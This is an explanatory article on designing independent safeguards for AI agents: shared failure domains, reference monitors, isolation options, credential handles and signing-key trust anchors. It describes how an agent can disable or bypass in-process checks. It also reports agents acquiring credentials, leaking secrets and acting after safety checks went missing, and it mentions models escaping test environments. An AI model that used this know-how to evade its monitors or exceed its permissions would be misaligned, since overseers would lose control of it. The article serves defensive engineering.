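# Independent safeguards for AI agents: how to tell whether controls fail together, and how to count the ones that survive

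## What it means for two safeguards to be independent

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. A safeguard is any mechanism meant to prevent, limit or detect a harmful action by an agent. Organisations that run agents often install several safeguards, expecting that if one fails, another will catch what it missed.

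That reasoning requires the safeguards to be independent, meaning that if one fails, the chance that the other fails stays the same. Two safeguards that share a password, a rule file or a blind spot are not independent. Together they can protect only about as well as one safeguard, even if a diagram shows them as two layers.

### An agent's parts and the safeguards around them

Anthropic's post *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts. The model is the trained AI system. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails the model works under. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or expense software. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach. An agent running on a laptop inside a company network has access to different data, and can do different damage, than the same agent on someone's phone.

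Engineers at Anthropic also use "harness", or "scaffold", for the whole program that processes the inputs, handles the model's tool calls and returns the results. "Runtime" is a less ambiguous name for that program. The model only produces output, usually text. When the output contains a request to use a tool, the runtime makes the call and attaches credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to another system that the caller has permission. So what an agent can do depends on its credentials as well as its model's ability.

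Safeguards can sit at several points along the path of an action. Suppose an agent is about to copy a file to an outside address. A check inside the runtime can compare the request with a list of rules before it leaves the program. The request may then pass through a tool gateway, a separate program that receives every tool call and refuses those its rules do not allow. A judge model is a second AI model that reads the proposed action, often with a record of what led up to it, and returns a verdict. A network proxy handles all traffic out of the machine and can block any address that is not on an approved list. A logging system records the agent's actions and may also be able to stop the agent when the record looks wrong.

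These measures are now conventional. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommend several of them in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), their voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They advise a strict list of permitted network addresses where possible, a monitored gateway for any remaining network access, and mechanisms that can quickly block or terminate an agent's activity.

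### The multiplication argument

Several weak safeguards can protect better than one stronger safeguard if their failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, work through the arithmetic for alignment techniques, meaning methods of building and training AI systems so that they do not cause harm, but it also applies to safeguards around an agent. Suppose one technique that fails one time in a hundred is replaced with ten that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, and harm occurs only when all ten fail together, the chance of harm is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion, which is a hundred million times lower than with the single technique.

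Then suppose the ten failures are perfectly correlated, so each technique fails exactly when the others do. The chance of harm is one in ten. Nine of the ten techniques add nothing, and the operator would have done better with the single technique that failed one time in a hundred.

The gap between those two results comes from one step in the calculation. For any two safeguards, A and B,

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

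Safeguards A and B are independent if B's probability of failing, given that A has failed, equals B's overall probability of failing. If each fails one time in ten and they are independent, both fail together one time in a hundred. If B fails in half of the cases in which A has failed, the joint rate is five in a hundred, and if B always fails when A does, it is ten in a hundred. With more safeguards, the joint rate is also multiplied by each one's probability of failing given that all the earlier ones have failed. Multiplying the overall failure rates instead assumes that they equal these conditional rates, and the safeguards having different names is not enough to justify that assumption.

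Partial dependence raises the chance that safeguards fail together by more than intuition suggests. Suppose that ten safeguards each fail one time in ten overall, but all rely on a single key. The key has a one in a thousand chance of being stolen, which would defeat all ten, and their other failures are independent. The chance that all ten fail is then almost exactly one in a thousand, nearly all of it due to theft of the key. This is ten million times the figure that plain multiplication gives. Adding an eleventh safeguard that relies on the same key would barely change that chance, and neither would greatly improving any of the ten if it still relied on the key.

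The arithmetic also treats failures as chance events, but an attacker looks for the weakest point, and a capable agent that runs into an obstacle may do the same. NIST, the NSA and CISA tell operators to design controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Against such an opponent, the rate at which a shared key leaks by accident is a poor guide to how often all ten safeguards will fail, and it is more useful to know that they share a key.

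The same caution applies to a common argument for layers. Huang (2026), in *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework*, lists six places to defend against prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. They range from the filter on incoming text to the monitoring of finished actions. Huang argues that an attack has to defeat all six defences, while the defender needs only one to succeed. The logic is sound, but defeating six layers may take fewer than six steps. If one rule service supplies four of the defences, an attacker who takes over that service defeats all four at once. Anthropic makes a more modest claim. It trains its models to recognise injected instructions, monitors live traffic and has outside testers attack its systems, but says that even together these safeguards are "not a guarantee".

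### Structural and statistical dependence

Safeguards can fail together in two quite different ways, and an operator who looks for only one of them will miss the other.

Two safeguards are structurally dependent when one failed component disables both. A check in the runtime and a tool gateway may be separate programs, written by separate teams, that read their rules from the same file. One wrong line in that file can make both programs allow the same action. An engineer can find such a dependence by examining which files, machines, accounts and suppliers each safeguard needs, and what stops working if one of them fails.

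Two safeguards can be statistically dependent even when both work as their builders intended, because they can still miss the same harmful actions. For example, two judge models trained on similar data might both mistake a cleverly disguised command for routine maintenance. A diagram of files and accounts wouldn't reveal this, so someone has to run both safeguards on the same harmful actions and count how many get past both. If each judge misses ten out of a hundred actions and the misses are independent, about one action should get past both. If the judges miss the same ten, all ten get past. The overlap could also be zero, which would be better than independence, and its size for real AI monitors has to be measured.

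Neither method of inspection can replace the other. A test on a hundred harmful actions usually runs while everything is working, so the results won't show that two safeguards share a key that someone could steal. Two judges can also have the same blind spots without sharing any component that an inventory would find.

Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with the rest over techniques that fail less often but in the same conditions. Suppose an operator's existing safeguard misses ten harmful actions in a hundred, and the operator is choosing a second. One candidate misses only five, but the existing safeguard misses those five too, so all five still get through. Another candidate misses twenty, independently of the first safeguard, so about two get through both. The second candidate is the better choice, even though it misses four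 times as many harmful actions on its own. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes and tentatively concluded that many failure modes are shared, with notable variation between techniques.

Companies that use AI to monitor AI face this question in practice. In October 2026 Chris Painter, the president of METR, which evaluates AI models, told the US Congress that the leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during testing. He cited the volume of data that researchers have to sift, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Federal guidance issued that month cautions against relying solely on such monitors. The guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that their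 models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

Engineers describe structural dependence in terms of *failure domains*, which are sets of components that one fault can disable together. Two programs on one machine share a failure domain with respect to its power supply. Moving one of them to a machine with a separate power supply removes that dependence, but if a single administrator account controls both machines, the programs still share a failure domain with respect to that account. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several safeguards from one shared cause, such as the theft of that account's password.

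A *trust anchor* is a key or piece of hardware that a system trusts without further proof and uses as the basis for trusting other things. For example, a program that receives new rules may verify their digital signature with a key it already holds. Nothing verifies that key, because the chain of checking has to end somewhere. If the anchor is bad, every check that relies on it can succeed and still give the wrong answer.

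A component is *compromised* when, through attack or error, it no longer does what its owner intends and may act against the owner. This is worse than an outage, because a compromised gateway can let everything through while reporting that it is working normally, whereas a crashed one may let nothing through, which is inconvenient but safe.

### The 1975 principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, and two of them bear directly on independence.

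Separation of privilege is the principle that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973, and they give the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and the rule that two people must both give the command to fire a nuclear weapon. They explain that the two keys can be physically separated and different programs, organisations or individuals made responsible for them, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose what the lock protects. Because the protection comes from this separation, two keys kept together protect no better than one.

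Least common mechanism is the principle that designers should minimise the machinery that several users share and all depend on. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking of people sharing one large computer. Any shared mechanism could leak information from one user to another, and it had to satisfy every user, which is harder than satisfying a few. If a function could be either a shared part of the operating system or a library routine that each user ran separately, they preferred the library routine, because a dissatisfied user could replace it.

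We can extend this principle slightly to cover safeguards by treating them as the "users" of the shared mechanism. NIST's catalogue of security controls partly makes this extension. Its entry, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SA-8(2) Least Common Mechanism*, widens the principle from users to components, so that different components of a system should not use the same mechanism to reach a resource.

The 1975 paper also contains an example of structural dependence, though the term is not the paper's. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a computer with three protection mechanisms. One confines each program to its own stretch of memory, another controls who may change those boundaries, and a third protects the marker that distinguishes the supervisor, the program in charge, from ordinary programs. The supervisor is part of all three. An error in the supervisor may give a program the wrong memory boundaries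 or privileges it should not have.

Saltzer and Schroeder considered some forms of sharing a virtue. In the same design, the hardware that separates users from each other also protects the supervisor from the users. They approved of this under economy of mechanism, their principle that a design should be small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line. Duplicating a shared part removes a common cause of failure, but it also gives engineers more code to get right. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to look closely at a design, not proof that it is unsound.

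### Defence in depth in the six-agency guidance

Defence in depth means using several protections together so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. The best-known illustration is the Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

In May 2026 six national cyber agencies endorsed defence in depth for AI agents in joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA and the NSA from the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies note that an agent contains both AI and conventional components, any of which may fail and bring down the whole system, and that defence in depth helps to avoid single points of failure. They advise operators to use overlapping layers of security controls,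 to place controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, and to give different functions to separate agents with strict boundaries between them.

"Overlapping" can mean two things here. Layers overlap in coverage when each could stop the same harmful action, which is what defence in depth requires. They can also overlap in what they depend on, which defeats the purpose of having several layers. The agencies come closest to drawing this distinction when they recommend "multiple independent monitoring systems" that compare the agent's reports with the system logs. However, they do not define "independent" or give operators a test for whether two monitors qualify. They also do not address whether the redundant agents they suggest for validating each other's outputs may run on the same model.

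The guidance does contain material for building a test. The agencies ask for regular assessments of an agent's ability to get past guardrails, monitors and human review. They also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for hazards in the interactions between components as well as in the components themselves, because they consider part-by-part analysis insufficient. One of their scenarios describes a structural dependence. An organisation gives a software-patching agent broad permission to write files on its devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The permission the agent needs for patching also lets it destroy the evidence that a log-based safeguard would use. Elsewhere, the agencies advise keeping agents in enclaves with no write access to logs, which would remove this dependence.

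However, the agencies also recommend a centralised policy decision point, a single service that approves or denies each request an agent makes. Such a service has advantages, such as letting a withdrawn permission take effect everywhere at once, but all the safeguards that rely on its decisions share a failure domain. An operator could follow both recommendations and end up with several overlapping layers that all depend on one service.

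### A server-maintenance agent with five safeguards

An invented example illustrates these relations. A company runs an agent that maintains its servers by installing updates, restarting failed services and freeing disk space. The agent's goal might be "minimize downtime for this server", a sample goal from *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the six-agency guidance. One server holds a customer database, and the harmful action the company fears is that the agent will copy this database to an outside address. All five safeguards in the table apply to that action.

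| Safeguard | What it does | Components it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Program check | Compares each tool call with the rules, inside the agent's runtime | R, B, K |
| Gateway | Compares each tool call with the rules, outside the runtime | B, K, A |
| Judge model | Reads each proposed action; a service holds the action until the model approves it | A, M |
| Network proxy | Blocks traffic to addresses that are not on an approved list | N |
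| Logging and halt | Records the agent's actions and stops the agent when an alarm goes off | A, S |

The letters stand for seven components:

- **R** is the agent runtime. The program check is part of it, so anything that can alter the runtime can also remove the check.
- **B** is the policy bundle, a package of rules and data that the company distributes to the programs which decide what the agent may do.
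- **K** is the signing key for the bundle. The program check and the gateway accept any bundle that carries a valid signature, and they ask for no other proof, so K serves as a trust anchor.
- **A** is an administrator account that can change the settings of the gateway, the judge model's service and the logging system.
- **M** is the model provider, the outside company that supplies the judge model.
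- **N** is the network team's account, which controls the proxy.
- **S** is the log store, where the records are kept.

B and K have separate entries because either can go wrong without the other. An employee may write a bad rule into a bundle that receives a genuine signature, and a thief with the key can sign a forged bundle even if the company's own rules are correct.

Failure here means compromise in the sense given above, such as a policy bundle that permits what it should forbid. The table doesn't cover a missing bundle, which is less dangerous because a well-built gateway might respond by refusing every call, keeping the database safe. Any one of the failures listed in a row disables that row's safeguard, and the example assumes that the lists are complete. The program check therefore works only while R, B and K are all sound. The database is exposed only if all five safeguards have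 failed. The table doesn't readily show the smallest number of component failures that would expose the database, or how many safeguards would still work after each failure.

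## Placing a safeguard beyond the agent's reach

In the server-maintenance example, the program check is the only safeguard whose row lists the agent runtime. The other four avoid this dependence only if they run somewhere the agent can't reach. Drawing them as separate boxes on a diagram doesn't show that they do. Computer security researchers worked out what would show it half a century before AI agents existed.

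### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. Existing defences, such as guarded buildings and protected communication lines, were aimed at outsiders. They did not stop a user with a valid account who could write and run programs from modifying the operating system to bypass or suspend its own security controls.

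The panel's answer was the *reference monitor*, the idea that a system checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what is authorised. The list can take the form of a grid, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and entries such as "read" or "execute". Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that carry out the check:

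- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The requirement that a check be "always invoked" also constrains any programs allowed to skip it. Anderson reasoned that these programs become part of the security mechanism, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. By that reasoning, if an operator leaves an agent a debugging route around the tool gateway, that route becomes part of the gateway and must meet the same requirements.

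The mechanism has to be small enough for someone to examine all of it, because testing can't show that it is secure. Organisations at the time hired "tiger teams" to break into their systems, and Anderson noted that every known attempt had succeeded. Even a failed attempt would have shown only that the system's security was unknown, since the next team might be better.

Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But for input and output the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran without that confinement, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the check, it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it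 several times.

A tamper-proof safeguard for an AI agent has to resist tampering by the agent itself. A check inside the runtime may be well protected from outside attackers and still be defenceless against code running beside it. The agent often has tools for editing files and starting programs, and it may remove a check simply because the check is in the way of a task. An in-process check may rarely fail in ordinary use, but its chance of failing is close to one when an attacker controls the process. That conditional probability is what matters, because the safeguard is meant for cases where the agent is compromised.

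Anderson also noted that a reference monitor depends on correct identification of users, physical protection, secure communications and working hardware. Two checks could meet all three reference monitor requirements and still rely on the same login service. Moving a check out of the agent's reach removes one shared dependency but not the ones Anderson listed.

### Six places to run a check

The options differ mainly in how much of the computer the check shares with the agent. The *kernel* is the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices for every program on the machine. A *container* gives a program its own view of files and the network, but the program still uses the host machine's kernel. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and the software that runs it is called a *hypervisor*.

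| Where the check runs | Compromise it survives | What it still shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | None reliably | The model, and the text the model reads |
| In the agent's process | A misled model that can act only through checked tool calls | Memory, files, user account, credentials |
| Under another user account | Takeover of the agent's process | Kernel, the machine's administrator account, hardware |
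| Outside the agent's container | Takeover of everything in the container | Kernel, container software, hardware |
| Outside the agent's virtual machine | Takeover of the agent's own kernel | Hypervisor, hardware |
| On a separate host | Takeover of the agent's whole machine | Network, and any common credentials, rules or administrators |

The items in the last row can be common to every other arrangement as well.

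A rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it. Microsoft tested written safety instructions, with no other control, on 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. The violation rate was 26.67%, and the company concluded that instruction-following alone should not count as a security boundary.

A check in the agent's process is ordinary code, so it works even when someone has persuaded the model to attempt a forbidden tool call. It no longer offers reliable protection if the agent can run its own code in that process or edit the program's files. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* also notes that some developers now build harnesses from plugins that users can replace, which makes such a harness a poor place for a check that must always hold.

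If the check runs under a different user account from the agent, the kernel stops the agent's process from writing to the check's memory or files, unless the permissions are badly set. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes the operating system as an enforcement mechanism that authorises requests from users and processes to act on files and other objects. A separate account stops protecting the check if the agent gains administrator rights on the machine or exploits a flaw in the kernel.

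A container narrows what the agent can reach but still shares the host's kernel, so some suppliers prefer virtual machines. Red Hat offers Kata Containers, which run each agent session in a virtual machine with its own kernel. It reports a test on one agent in which sandbox isolation alone cut the success rate of credential theft from 67% to zero. Red Hat sells this kind of product, but the size of the drop is hard to dismiss. Its claim that a compromised agent can't escape its kernel boundary is too strong, because a hypervisor is software and can have flaws too. Anderson's panel considered this design in 1972. The design put the security mechanism in the control program that divides one machine into several virtual ones, so that program had to be verified.

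The panel also wanted the Air Force to evaluate spreading an operating system's functions across physically separate machines. A check on a separate host shares no kernel, hypervisor or hardware with the agent. This separation makes the check tamper-proof, but doesn't ensure that it is always invoked. *Agent Safety is a Box*, by Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes how to get both. The agent runs in a closed environment whose only opening is a gateway, and the network blocks all other traffic from the agent so that it can't go around the gateway.

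The gateway may therefore depend on whoever controls the network. Its row in the server-maintenance example leaves out the network team's account, which is correct only if the database itself rejects requests from anywhere but the gateway.

### Microsoft's rebuild of Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such systems running. Two Microsoft engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, described in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) how their team rebuilt the product after a year in production. The first design kept the harness, the code the model wrote, the tools and the credentials on one machine. Four incidents, none of which involved an attacker, showed what was missing:

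- The agent acquired a login credential for itself, because nothing separated it from the machinery that issues credentials.
- It sent a test image to an outside text-recognition service, because no network boundary lay between the agent and the public internet.
- It copied a customer's secret into its findings and its memory, because no filter lay between tool output and the model.
- It shut down a virtual machine after some of its safety checks had become unavailable, because no enforcement point outside the agent insisted on the missing evidence.

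Mehta and Agarwal argue that better checks in the same process as the agent would not have helped with the first incident. Such a check can inspect a command before it runs, but the agent can examine the check and then change, stop or bypass it.

In the new design, the agent's reasoning and orchestration stay in a trusted runtime. The code the model writes, and the tools it uses, run in a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine that belongs to one agent and connects to the runtime through a narrow interface. Inside the microVM the agent can install packages, start programs and read any file. The policy, the tool set-up and the process for issuing credentials are outside the microVM and share no file system with it. A boundary the model can't modify blocks outgoing traffic by default, so if the agent tried to send an image to an outside service, the request would not leave. The team chose microVMs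 over containers because containers share the host's kernel.

Anderson's size requirement is harder to satisfy here because the trusted runtime runs the agent's loop as well as holding the controls, and it has to process whatever the microVM returns. Mehta and Agarwal do not claim that anyone has verified the whole runtime. A flaw in how it processes those messages could let the agent affect the trusted side, and every control there would then share the failure.

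#### Credentials the agent can use but not hold

Isolation created a new problem because tools inside the microVM still have to log in to outside services. If the team put real credentials in the microVM, any program running there could read them. Limiting network access to approved addresses would not be enough protection, since a thief might send a stolen credential to a code-hosting site that the agent needs for its work.

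The team's solution was to give the tools an *opaque handle*, a stand-in that is worthless anywhere except at a proxy on the boundary. A tool asks for a credential in its usual way and receives a handle. When the tool sends its request, the proxy checks the handle against four limits:

- **One call:** the handle works only during the tool call that requested it.
- **One destination:** a handle for one code repository does not work for another on the same site.
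- **One operation:** permission to update one branch of the code does not include permission to administer the repository.
- **One use:** the handle expires when the request is complete, so replaying it achieves nothing.

If the request passes, the proxy adds a short-lived real credential to the outgoing request. The credential never enters the microVM's files or memory, or the model's context (the text the model works from). A hijacked agent can still misuse the call it is authorised to make at that moment, but it has no credential to keep for later. However, many tools then depend on the proxy, and the keys behind it also need protection.

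Handles protect only the credentials that a tool uses to log in. A legitimate command can still return a password in its output, as happened with the customer's secret. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes sensitive values from tool output before the model receives them, but it misses any value it doesn't recognise.

#### Limits set by the caller's role

An agent shared by people with different permissions is open to the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone who lacks a permission gets a more privileged program to use it for them. A junior user could ask the agent to do something they aren't allowed to do directly, or could plant an instruction in its shared memory that takes effect when an administrator later uses the agent.

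Mehta and Agarwal propose using the caller's role to set up the agent's environment before the model starts reasoning. The role determines which tools are present, which memory the agent can read or write, which resources it can reach and which credentials the proxy may insert. Readers can observe, users can chat without changing shared behaviour, operators can manage shared settings, and administrators can approve or delegate high-privilege actions. The agent can never widen the caller's authority, though the environment can narrow it. If the role were only stated in a prompt, the same limits would depend on the model obeying them.

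#### The gaps that remain

None of this stops the agent from taking an authorised but wrong action. For now, the agent may read freely but may not delete, and a person must approve every change to a production system. The team is building a guard outside the agent's reasoning loop that would score each action by its operation, its target and the evidence for it, and let low-risk actions proceed. The engineers call this their least settled layer. They don't say how the guard would get its evidence, which matters because if the agent supplied it, a compromised agent could mislead the guard without changing its code.

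The team also keeps finding holes. It recently closed one in which an action blocked through one tool was still possible through another channel that bypassed the checks, which violates the "always invoked" requirement. Another hole let an outside tool server extend what it offered after the operator had approved it, and the protocol could not detect the change.

### The Agent Governance Toolkit's trust boundary

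Microsoft also publishes the Agent Governance Toolkit, free software that checks agents' actions against policy, but it is usually placed differently. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes the policy engine as "the kernel for AI agents" and the design as "multiple independent layers that each address different threat categories".

The comparison with a kernel suggests a separation that the standard installation lacks. Microsoft's *Architecture*, the documentation for version 4.0.0, says that the kernel is a metaphor and "the enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter", the program that runs the agent's own Python code. A post by Microsoft (2026) likewise says that the toolkit adds its policy controls and audit log "in the same process". So the policy engine and the agent share one process and one trust boundary in this installation. *Architecture* notes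 that every Python-based agent framework has the same boundary.

For high-security use, Microsoft recommends running each agent in its own container with the policy software inside. The container protects the host and other agents from the agent inside it, but it doesn't protect the policy software, which is in the same container. If the agent takes over its process, the policy check is gone and only the container remains as a safeguard.

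The toolkit can also run outside the agent's process. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, by a Microsoft employee who posts as mosiddi (2026), describes a "sidecar" arrangement, in which the policy engine runs in its own container next to the agent's and the two communicate over the machine's internal network. An attacker who controls the agent's process then can't directly edit the engine's memory, although both containers normally use the same kernel. But the engine only checks the actions that the agent's side sends it, so a compromised agent can skip the check unless something else blocks unapproved actions. NVIDIA makes the general point that a control is ineffective if the agent can decline to invoke it.

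Another problem with Microsoft's phrase "multiple independent layers" is that layers don't back each other up if each deals with a different threat. For example, encrypting messages between agents won't stop an agent from deleting a file when the policy engine wrongly allows it.

Sharing a process also affects credentials. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that the toolkit doesn't track or withdraw an agent's credentials as the agent moves between tasks in a session. An agent that received an email token for one task still has it during the next, and so does anyone who takes over the agent then. The Azure SRE Agent's single-use handles avoid this problem.

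### Judging actions without their context

Outside enforcement can lack the context needed to judge an action. A gateway that receives a request to restart a server may not have access to the conversation, plan or evidence behind it. Mehta and Agarwal concede that no policy can classify such actions from the command alone. Restarting an idle test machine is routine, but the same command could be disastrous on a server that a hospital depends on. Microsoft makes the related complaint that existing policy tools don't model an agent's loop, so they have no way to determine when to run a check or what information to collect for it.

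Moving a check inside the agent is not enough to catch harmful sequences of individually permitted actions. The Agent Governance Toolkit usually runs in the agent's process, yet Microsoft says it doesn't detect them. If the policy allows an agent to read a database and send chat messages, the agent can post the customer list in a public channel. What a check can detect depends on both where it runs and what information its designers collect.

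Some useful limits need very little context. Brooker gives the example of a rule that no refund may exceed the purchase price and each order gets only one refund. A gateway can enforce this using only the order record, without knowing the agent's reasoning, so the maximum loss is known even if an attacker has written every word the model reads. Forrester's *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes a similar method that ties a limit to an invoice number, so starting more copies of the agent doesn't get around it.

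Other decisions need context, and the origin of that context matters. A gateway can keep its own record of earlier calls, which a compromised agent can't rewrite if it has no access to it. The agent's account of its own intentions is much weaker evidence. NVIDIA proposes a sensible rule for using doubtful information: risk signals may reduce an agent's authority but never increase it. Under this rule, a compromised agent that hides a warning gains nothing beyond the access it already had. By contrast, the toolkit settings that mosiddi describes give each agent a trust score out of 1,000, which can rise with a good record. An agent that scores 900 or more gets full system access and can modify policies. Operators can and should change these settings, because a patient attacker could raise an agent's score enough to modify the policies.

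There is still a good case for keeping a check inside the agent, because the check can use the full conversation, catch honest mistakes early and stop a bad plan before the agent acts on any of it. NVIDIA calls policy-aware planning inside the harness useful but advisory. An operator should count such a check as a working safeguard when the log store fails, for example, but not when the agent's runtime fails, even if the check stopped thousands of bad actions the day before.

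### Latency and lost autonomy

Moving a check out of the agent's process adds little delay for most agents. Microsoft reports that a policy decision takes less than 0.1 milliseconds in a single process. A distributed installation adds 1 to 10 milliseconds for the network round trip, and checked messages between agents take 5 to 50 milliseconds in total, mostly for cryptography and the network. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one incident, but at 10 milliseconds each, 300 calls would add three seconds to work that might otherwise take an engineer an hour.

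Human approval takes far longer. One of mosiddi's sample policies requires two people to approve any deletion or production change and gives them 30 minutes to respond, which is 600 times the three seconds. Mehta and Agarwal say that if every meaningful action needs approval, the person is still operating the system "one click at a time".

They argue that outside controls can restore some of this autonomy, because an operator can let an agent do more unsupervised if the environment limits the damage it can do. So far, agents have gained autonomy mostly in investigation. An incident or a scheduled task can start the agent with nobody in the chat, but changes to production still wait for a person. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* illustrates which actions might still need approval. An agent pays routine invoices under authority limited to that task, but a subscription renewal goes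 to an independent approval step because it is a new commitment.

People may also review each request more carefully when there are fewer of them. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists unsafe decisions by people under time pressure among the risks that remain after all its controls are applied. Someone who has to approve hundreds of harmless restarts in a day may not notice a harmful one.

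## Shared keys and independent trust anchors

A gateway on a separate machine may be out of the agent's reach, but it still acts on new rules from the company, identity tokens from the agents that call it, and commands from administrators. An attacker may control part of the network that carries these messages, so the gateway uses cryptographic keys to tell genuine messages from forgeries. If several safeguards rely on the same key, whoever steals it can forge messages that all of them will accept, even if they run on separate machines.

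### From a signature to a trust anchor

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute the signature, a number, from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the message but can't make new signatures. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

In the server-maintenance example, the gateway already holds the public half of K, the key for policy bundles, so one check is enough. Larger systems usually put other keys in between, and the gateway would then work through a chain:

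1. Check the bundle's signature with the public key that came with it.
2. Read the certificate for that key, which is a signed statement of who owns it.
3. Check the certificate's signature with the key of the authority that issued it.
4. Repeat this for the authority's own certificate, until the chain reaches a key on the gateway's list of trust anchors.
5. Reject the bundle if any check fails or the chain ends anywhere else.

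Web browsers follow the same procedure. A certificate authority signs a website's certificate with an intermediate key, a root key signs the intermediate's certificate, and the root certificate ships with the browser (Hurst 2026, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*).

If every check succeeds, someone with access to the right private key signed this exact text. The rules could still be misguided or out of date, and the signer may not have been the key's rightful owner.

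The anchor's safety depends on how it was installed. A chip maker can build an anchor into hardware, or a company can copy one into the disk image it starts its servers from. Anyone who can change that image can replace the company's public key with their own, so they don't need to steal the company's private key. The specification of The Update Framework, a widely used design for distributing software updates safely, assumes that a good copy of the first trusted file arrived with the software by a route outside the framework. It doesn't try to secure that first installation.

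Other things being equal, a longer chain is weaker because a thief needs only one of its keys. If a chain has three keys and each independently has a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. A browser is even more exposed because it trusts many authorities, and most of them can issue a certificate for any site.

### One key for policy, identity and logs

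In the example, K signs only policy bundles. Suppose the company wanted fewer keys to look after, so it also used K to sign log records and the agents' identity tokens. A thief with K could sign a bundle that permits copying the customer database to an outside address. The thief could then sign a token that identifies the caller as the company's backup agent, which has good reason to read the database, and log records that show a routine backup.

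Every check would succeed. The gateway would find a valid bundle and a valid token, and an investigator would find valid records. Copies of the true records, stored where the thief can't write, might still reveal the theft, but only if someone compared them with the forged ones.

An accurate audit log can still be misleading if an attacker has stolen an agent's identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations go too long without changing them, share them across agents or protect them poorly. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an intruder takes over a procurement agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The log looks legitimate because it records these as the actions of a trusted agent.

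*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) treats the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to having the signing key, because the resulting signatures pass the same checks. It cites a 2008 break-in at Red Hat, which kept its signing key in custom hardware and believed that the key never left it. The intruder used the signing system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. Red Hat then had no secure way to withdraw its customers' trust in those packages.

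Fedora, a related Linux distribution, suffered a break-in at about the same time, on a server that held its signing key. A passphrase protected the key, but staff typed it on that same server. Fedora replaced the key and signed the package that delivered the new one with the old, possibly stolen key. An attacker with the old key could have delivered a different replacement key the same way.

### Roles, thresholds and expiry in The Update Framework

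Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework, or TUF, so that an update system could lose some of its keys and stay safe. The same design suits policy bundles, since they are also files that a central publisher sends to many machines. TUF divides the publisher's authority into four main roles, each with its own keys:

- **Root** lists the keys that may act for every role, including root itself.
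- **Targets** lists the files that clients may install, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each.
- **Snapshot** lists which versions of these lists belong together. The 2010 paper calls it "release".
- **Timestamp** regularly signs a short statement of which snapshot is the latest.

The division limits what a thief gains. The next table follows the 2010 analysis and assumes that the attacker can also intercept clients' requests. In a "freeze", clients keep receiving old files whose signatures are still valid, so they don't detect that a new version exists. For a policy bundle, that could leave a dangerous permission in effect after the company has withdrawn it.

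| Roles the attacker controls | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Freeze clients until other signed files expire |
| Snapshot | Nothing yet |
| Targets | Nothing yet |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Freeze clients, or give them a mix of files that never belonged together |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Install malicious files |
| Root | All of the above |

A role can also use a *threshold* scheme, in which a file is valid only if at least *t* of the role's *n* keys have signed it, so an attacker with *t* − 1 keys can't forge a valid file. Samuel and colleagues recommend thresholds for the root and targets roles, and think one key each is usually enough for timestamp and snapshot.

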